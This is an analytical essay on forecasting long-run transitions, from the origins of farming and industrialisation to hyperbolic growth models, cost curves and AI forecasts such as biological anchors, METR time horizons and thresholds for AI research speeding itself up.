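Farming is a better test because its inventors were much further apart. People began to cultivate plants independently in southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Africa, Mesoamerica, South America and eastern North America. They all did so within the 11,700 years since the last ice age, though people had lived in the first four regions for roughly 50,000 years or more. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in those 50,000 years, the chance of all four starting after the ice age would be (11,700/50,000)⁴, or 0.3%.

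Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming became possible in many places at once when the ice age ended, because the ice-age climate had been too dry and unstable, with too little carbon dioxide for productive crops. Mills and colleagues make a similar argument about oxygen. Once conditions allowed it, farming was very likely to begin somewhere, but it still began thousands of years apart in different places. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* warns that first cases are by definition unrepresentative. Most people went on foraging while a few communities grew cereals, and some societies never took up farming on their own.

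The Industrial Revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread. Robert Allen attributes it to high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Joel Mokyr emphasises a culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as Britain until the late 1700s and mainly lacked conveniently located coal and overseas colonies. If Pomeranz is right, a modest difference in geography determined where industry began.

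Economists' formal models also differ on the role of luck. In Oded Galor and David Weil's model, growing population and improving technology eventually make education worthwhile, and the economy takes off. In Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura's model, an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, and chance can decide which. Charles Jones simulated the economy from 25,000 BCE and found that the most important factor in the transition to modern growth was arguably a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, which makes the date of the transition depend on institutions.

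Industrialisation began only once, but this doesn't show that it was improbable, because railways and factories reached other continents within decades, before it could begin there independently. Likewise, a single origin doesn't show that an evolutionary step was improbable if the first success prevented later ones.

### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats farming and industry as two members of a series. In each mode, output grows exponentially at a fixed rate, until a faster mode that began as a tiny part of the economy overtakes it. He fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years:

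| Mode | Doubling time | When it overtook the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE (start of the data) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next transition brings a similar acceleration, output will double every one to two and a half weeks. The date of that transition is much less certain. If industry had multiplied output by only as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of comparing the modes give dates between 2067 and 2120.

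Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. This fit gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with all the data, but put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that "timing estimates" were less reliable than estimates of growth rates. An alternative version, a simple sum of four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000. It actually grew 37-fold.

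His preferred version has matched growth since then less well. It implies that growth in 2000 was midway through the change from farming's rate to industry's, and that output should have doubled in about 13 years. By standard estimates, it took 19 years. His data include an extra allowance for new kinds of goods, but adding a similar allowance to the standard estimates would shorten the doubling time only to about 16 years.

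In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed testing his model against the distant past. The model does not allow for a sudden creative revolution 50,000 years ago, which many archaeologists once believed in, and he cites finds that point to a more gradual change. These finds support his model, but gradual change also fits continuous acceleration. A more basic limitation is that his extrapolation rests on three changes of growth rate, one of which is the switch from animal brain growth to human population growth.

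### One accelerating curve

Hyperbolic models dispense with separate modes. They assume that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential when B is 0, and output reaches infinity at a finite date when B is above 0. If only pairs of objects combine, the adjacent possible leads to a curve of the second kind, with B equal to 1, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of objects.

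In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes how accurately their equation had matched past data. The population growth rate peaked a few years after they published and has since fallen below 1% a year.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gave the idea its most careful statistical form. He added a small rate of decay and random shocks, so that an event such as a plague affects all later growth, and fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Since output doubled between 2000 and 2019, the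 next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, and infinitely many would take about 41 years in total, ending in 2060. Roodman's full model puts the median date of the explosion earlier, at 2047, because it predicts faster growth than the world has recently had.

He doesn't expect infinite output, but thinks the result suggests that the economy is less stable than it looks. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero. A model can therefore predict a sharp change without showing whether it will be a boom or a disaster.

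The date was insensitive to some errors in the data. Raising or lowering all the figures in line with their uncertainty, which is by far the largest for the earliest ones, moved it only between 2043 and 2050. It was more sensitive to the last few decades. With data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of observations postponed it by 16 years. With another economist's estimates of early output, and data again ending in 2000, it was 2022. The model's errors were also systematic, since output was above its predictions during the nineteenth century and has fallen further and further below them since 1960.

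The model gives even less consistent results on whether take-off was bound to happen. When Roodman started from a million years ago, it gave a 98% chance that growth would never explode, but when he started from 10,000 BCE, that chance was less than one in a billion. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the later economy was about 30 times as large. But it also depends on three very uncertain early data points and on whether one rule can describe growth both before and after language.

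Economists attribute the recent slowdown to a change in population growth. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that models in which ideas become harder to find are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880. On this account, the earlier trend can be used to predict future growth only if something restores the loop.

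Critics such as the Foundation for American Innovation object that explosive growth depends too finely on the returns to accumulated inputs. Growth fades if those returns are slightly too low, and output heads toward infinity if they are slightly higher. Roodman makes the opposite objection to standard economics, that its models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows steadily. Both are right about the mathematics, so choosing between the models depends on measurements of those returns.

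### The quality of the early data

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that nobody has adequate data for the hyperbolic curve before modern times. An influential 1993 paper by Michael Kremer used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE that Garfinkel traced to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Such errors can change whether growth appears to accelerate. Kremer's figures for world population are 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and every 1,130 years afterwards, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for 1 CE was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, which would mean that growth slowed.

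Garfinkel found that archaeological data, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, are weak evidence against the hyperbola. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well. However, he mainly tests the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), and evidence against that claim doesn't rule out Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55.

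In reply, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that the figures for 1 CE are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. He also argued that a series of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and fits the best available data, from 1500 onward, very badly. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats both continuous acceleration and a new growth mode as possible explanations of modern growth. Garfinkel's criticism is strongest against anyone who uses the ancient figures to choose between the two explanations.

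### Milestones that converge on the present

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil measured acceleration by the time between milestones instead of by output. He plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how long ago each happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the intervals getting shorter towards the present. Kurzweil concludes that evolution and technology form one accelerating process. He expects it to culminate in a "singularity" around 2045, a date he based on trends in computing.

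According to Roodman, François Meyer proposed a law of acceleration as early as 1947, based on four dates: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about 0.4 times as long as the previous one, so if the pattern continued, the milestones would converge around 2180.

Such lists depend on who compiles them. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list might include both the telephone and the computer but treat a hundred thousand years of stone tools as one entry. Suppose important events occur at a constant rate, but historians record about as many from the past 100 years as from the 900 years before that, or the 9,000 before those. The gaps between recorded events will shrink in proportion to their age, and the points will follow a straight line to the present no matter when someone draws the chart. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who drew up a similar list,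 warned in 2007 that this effect of memory could create an illusion of acceleration.

Kurzweil responded by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum, which showed the same trend. This makes it unlikely that he picked the events to suit his argument. But all the compilers lived in the twentieth century or later and wrote for readers who care more about recent events, so the lists could all share a bias toward the recent past. Theodore Modis, who had assembled many of the lists, rejected the singularity and expected the rate of change to slow down.

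In 2018, Andrey Korotayev reanalysed Modis's and Kurzweil's milestones, along with a separate Russian list. A hyperbola fitted each set almost perfectly, reaching infinity in 2029 for the Modis and Kurzweil milestones and in 2027 for the Russian list. He interprets those dates as a turning point after which change will slow. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the first event's age. If someone chose 28 dates uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale from ten years to a billion years ago, age alone would account for about 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the gaps.

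Defenders of the acceleration claim can offer a mechanism. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives trends that go to infinity from the equation for the adjacent possible, while noting that in some versions the ageing of old innovations prevents this. But a possible mechanism for real acceleration isn't evidence that a list of remembered events measures it. A fairer test would fix the criteria for a milestone in advance, then have people apply them to equally detailed records of each period, but no such records exist for most of prehistory.

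### Cost curves

Forecasts of technology have done better with a narrower quantity, the cost of making one particular thing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building aircraft fell by a fixed percentage with every doubling of the total number built. If the fall is 20%, the hundredth aircraft costs 80% as much as the fiftieth. This relation, Wright's law, is a power law:

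cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

In a generalised form of Moore's law, cost depends on time instead, falling by a fixed percentage each year. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. If production grows by 25% a year, a cost that falls by 20% each time production doubles also falls by about 7% a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies. They pretended to stand at some past date, estimated the trend from the preceding years and compared the forecast with what happened. Their model adds a random shock to the trend every year. In its simplest form, the expected squared error, measured in logarithms of cost, is

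K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With yearly shocks of about 10% and five years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of 0.55, which means that cost could easily be 1.7 times too high or too low. With 20 years of data, the factor is about 1.5.

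After allowing for correlation between successive shocks, Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors for many technologies and time spans followed one distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law in a similar way and found that it did only slightly better than Moore's. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), also ranked Wright's law first, with Moore's close behind. These tests may slightly overstate the accuracy of both laws, because people keep long cost records mainly for technologies that succeeded.

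Incremental improvement is easier to forecast than a new regime, partly because it can happen in more ways. Many different changes can make a solar panel cheaper, while a new regime may depend on one particular combination, such as an engine, cheap coal and a mine that needs pumping. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria was easier to predict than their use of citrate for the same reason. A cost curve also requires a technology that already exists. In 1700 nobody could have plotted the cost of rail travel or estimated how much it varied from year to year.

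Farmer and Lafond also had far more evidence than Hanson and Roodman. They could check thousands of forecasts against later data and discard a method that failed, while Hanson and Roodman each have one world history with two great accelerations, farming and industry. Another acceleration may be coming, as their models predict, but it would take several more to learn how far to trust the predicted dates.

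## Forecasts of AI based on trends and on evolution

AI forecasters already have a working example of intelligence, the human brain. Some estimate how hard AI will be to develop from how much evolution it took to produce the brain. Others extrapolate from the measured trend in what AI systems can do.

### What evolution's success implies

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two easily confused arguments, both based on the premise that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. The argument from problem difficulty is that workable designs for intelligence therefore can't be very hard to find, so engineers should find one too, by whatever method. The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms is that fast enough computers could repeat the search that natural selection carried out.

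To estimate the computing speed required, they started with 10^19 insects, gave each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and added a factor of ten for other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running these neurons at 10^9 times normal speed. They put the requirement at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. (Their own inputs suggest a lower end nearer 10^34, even if each neuron needs only one operation per simulated second.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so at that rate even 10^31 was about a century away.

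Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection on immune systems and the constant production of lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing among these figures. With that much uncertainty, the second argument can't give a date.

Both arguments also depend on the premise about luck, which our own existence can't establish because of the observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that this effect doesn't undermine. Crows, elephants and dolphins all developed complex cognition from simple nervous systems, so that stretch of evolution is probably not extremely hard. And in Carter's model, more than one hard step is very unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.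 This is encouraging if the hard parts of AI correspond to the late parts of brain evolution. But they acknowledge that nervous systems might evolve easily and still nearly always be of a kind that can't be scaled up, with the first kind to appear preventing others from evolving. Human-level intelligence would then be rare, and we couldn't tell this from the dates of the steps.

### Evolution's computation as a ceiling

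Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the comparison into a forecast. She asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. One of her estimates of the computation required was the total that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second each = 10^41 operations

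The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm, because our ancestors and their contemporaries were small for most of the period.

She combined this figure with five others. Three assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in how much experience the network needs before it gets feedback on its performance. Another assumes the network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

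| Basis of the estimate | Median operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
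| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra therefore used evolution mainly as an upper bound, since she thought it 90% likely that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough. She pointed out that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had used less computation than evolution did in a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

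To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra also had to forecast how much algorithms would improve, how far the price of computation would fall and how much more people would be willing to spend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists these three factors. Cotra's median date was 2052, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

In a 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt proposed 1.79 × 10^40 operations, less than a fifth of the original figure. This change is small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude that the medians span. Two omissions matter more: the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, and it counts only the search on one planet where intelligence did evolve. If only one such planet in a million produces intelligence, repeating the search until it succeeded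 would take about 10^47 operations on average.

The assumptions about algorithms now look too cautious. For three of her six estimates, including the evolution estimate, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required about every two years, and she expected slower progress for the others. Even the faster rate gives only an eightfold reduction between 2020 and 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate of threefold a year, or about 700-fold over the same period, and cite growth in training computation of four to five times a year. The largest training runs of 2020 used a few times 10^23 operations, so if that growth continued, the largest of 2026 would use a few times 10^27. With 700-fold better algorithms, that is equivalent to roughly 10^30 operations using 2020 algorithms. This is within about a factor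 of ten of the estimate with feedback after seconds or minutes, but 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate.

Current models complete some software tasks that take a skilled person a working day, so the lower estimates now look more accurate than the higher ones. But the economy isn't growing ten times as fast, and figures for training computation since 2024 are uncertain.

### Whether engineers have to repeat evolution's search

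Steven Byrnes thinks that comparing AI development to evolution misdescribes how people build things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, he divides the analogy into three claims. The first is that an outer search, such as evolution or gradient descent, finds an inner algorithm. The second is that the outer search does the real design work, so its operators don't understand the result. The third is that the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, as a person can answer a question without any further evolution. Byrnes finds it plausible that AI will fit two of these claims but expects it not to fit all three.

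He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within one lifetime to training, and evolution to the engineers themselves. His main reason is that automated search suits things that are quick to run and extremely complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but rest on a few simple principles. People designed all the well-known ones, as the Wright brothers designed their aircraft, rather than finding them by automated search.

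If Byrnes is right, the most relevant of Cotra's estimates is the one based on a human lifetime. A brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age 32, before any upward adjustment, and the largest training runs passed that figure years ago. AI would still need a better learning algorithm, and we can't use the history of life or a trend in computing power to predict when someone will invent it.

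The best reply to Byrnes is that language models fit all three claims better than he expected. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but training found the methods by which a model learns from examples in its prompt. Researchers had to analyze the internals of small networks to discover even how they add. Once trained, a model can work for hours with its parameters fixed. Byrnes considered GPT-3 but argued that learning without changing the parameters wouldn't be enough, because people keep updating their knowledge while they think about a problem. He may still be right about general intelligence, but models with fixed parameters now do far more than GPT-3 could.

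His objection also doesn't affect the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't depend on engineers copying evolution. It doesn't lower the odds that 10^41 operations would be enough either, since engineers would choose another method only if it needed less computation. It is, however, a reason against using evolution's computation to predict a date.

### Surprises and regularities

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that forecasters should expect surprises as scale increases, but should also expect many findings to still hold. One of his examples of a surprise is data storage. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Cheaper storage made a different kind of AI practical, and during those years IBM published a translation system that learned from millions of sentences. His other examples are grokking, learning from examples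 in a prompt, and deep neural networks, which beat simpler methods only when they have plenty of data and computing power.

He placed these changes at around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that anyone who extrapolates trends should also expect trends to break more and more often. This is the weakest part of his case, because a list drawn up in 2022 will tend to include more recent events than old ones, as lists of historical milestones do. He acknowledged that his list probably had this bias.

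Steinhardt based the other half of his position on biology, where findings often carry over between very different systems, though in economics they often don't. He suspects that the difference lies in how quickly researchers can run controlled experiments, which is an advantage for machine learning. As a test, he proposed seeing whether researchers would find, within five years, regularities in neural networks that survived repeated transitions. Most of that time has passed, and the results are mixed. The laws for loss have held up well, but the relation between loss and scores on particular tasks often breaks down.

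This suggests judging different kinds of forecast separately. A forecaster might predict that an overall measure will keep rising at its recent rate, that AI will gain a given ability by a given date, or that progress will enter a new regime in which AI speeds up its own development.

### How overall trends have held up

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The table projects both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

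| Model | Released | At 207 days per doubling | At 89 days per doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 8.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 15 hours | about 12 hours |

Within a year, the long-run trend was too low by nearly a factor of four. The faster trend did much better, but METR had fitted it to data that included the first three models, so only the last row tests it. (The 2025 measurements predate a change in METR's calculations that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%.)

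The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. With the same January data, it is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. It also depends on the tasks, since the doubling time measured from 2023 was 165 days with the older set of tasks and 131 with the new one. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper although the models were the same.

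This measure is now reaching its limit. In spring 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements of longer horizons unreliable with its current tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new results, warns that METR may skip some models. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon, which is longer than 89 days but much shorter than 207.

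The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, has been steadier. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend implied about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The slower rate from before April 2024 would have implied about 158. Epoch's newer estimate, 14 points a year since September 2024, is almost the same.

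Extending the recent trend has therefore worked well for about a year, but it would have failed in early 2024 because the rate was about to change.

### The date of a particular ability

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Over the same period, the ECI trend implies a rise of only about seven points. A steady overall trend can therefore include a jump from under 1% to over 60% on a single test.

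The date of success also depends on how testers set up the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. A prediction of 90% by the end of 2026 would already have been correct on the second harness but not yet on the first.

Experienced forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, would be about 13% by mid-2022. The actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) predicted 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.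 The institute reported in 2026 that, judging by recent test results, its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Longer-range forecasts have changed a great deal. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060. In a larger survey a year later, it was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 it was 2031. In July 2026 it was October 2032, slightly later even though progress had been fast. The median for a weaker version of the question was August 2028.

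In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. These dates differ from those on Metaculus partly because the definitions differ. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Metaculus question includes assembling a model car.

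The experts underestimated test scores, but their dates for AGI aren't necessarily too late by a similar amount. Developers can train models on tasks like those in a test, and success on such tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Still, so many errors in the same direction are a good reason to raise one's own forecasts of test scores.

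### AI research that speeds itself up

People often call the possible new regime recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. METR (2026) noted that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues instead define self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI causes AI progress to speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

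Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. This loop sustains an acceleration if

r × e × k > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and k is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues take r as 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and k as 6.5. The loop then needs e to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would add about 4.5 points, and those 4.5 points would have to double research effort in turn.

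Nobody has measured e directly, so the researchers estimated it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when such tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over those 16 points puts e at about 9% per point, but self-sustaining acceleration would have required about a tenfold gain. They think even fourfold is probably exaggerated. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make e only 2–4%. The researchers conclude that current feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

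That conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Published estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold a year. If research effort only triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the fourfold figure would exceed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, r is smaller and the threshold is higher.

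An average over 16 points also hides any recent change in e. Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and its models' choices were better half the time in 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison shows that AI is becoming more useful for research, but it can't be converted into a value of e.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that stage becomes, the total computation can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts, and think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than in the broader ones that affect the economy. Research also needs experiments, which used most of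 OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and some better algorithms help only in larger training runs.

Some models of this loop reach infinity at a finite date, as hyperbolic models of economic growth do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that this requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each new model takes at least a month to build, infinitely many generations take infinitely many months, however large each improvement is, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

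Forecasts of this regime vary with the question asked. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. Both could be right, because even if a system did all of its developers' research, growth might still not triple if new ideas became harder to find faster than the system improved. Unlike forecasts of test scores, these forecasts can't be checked against earlier cases. Laboratories could at least measure e by giving randomly chosen research teams a newer model while others keep the old one, and comparing how much each group achieves.
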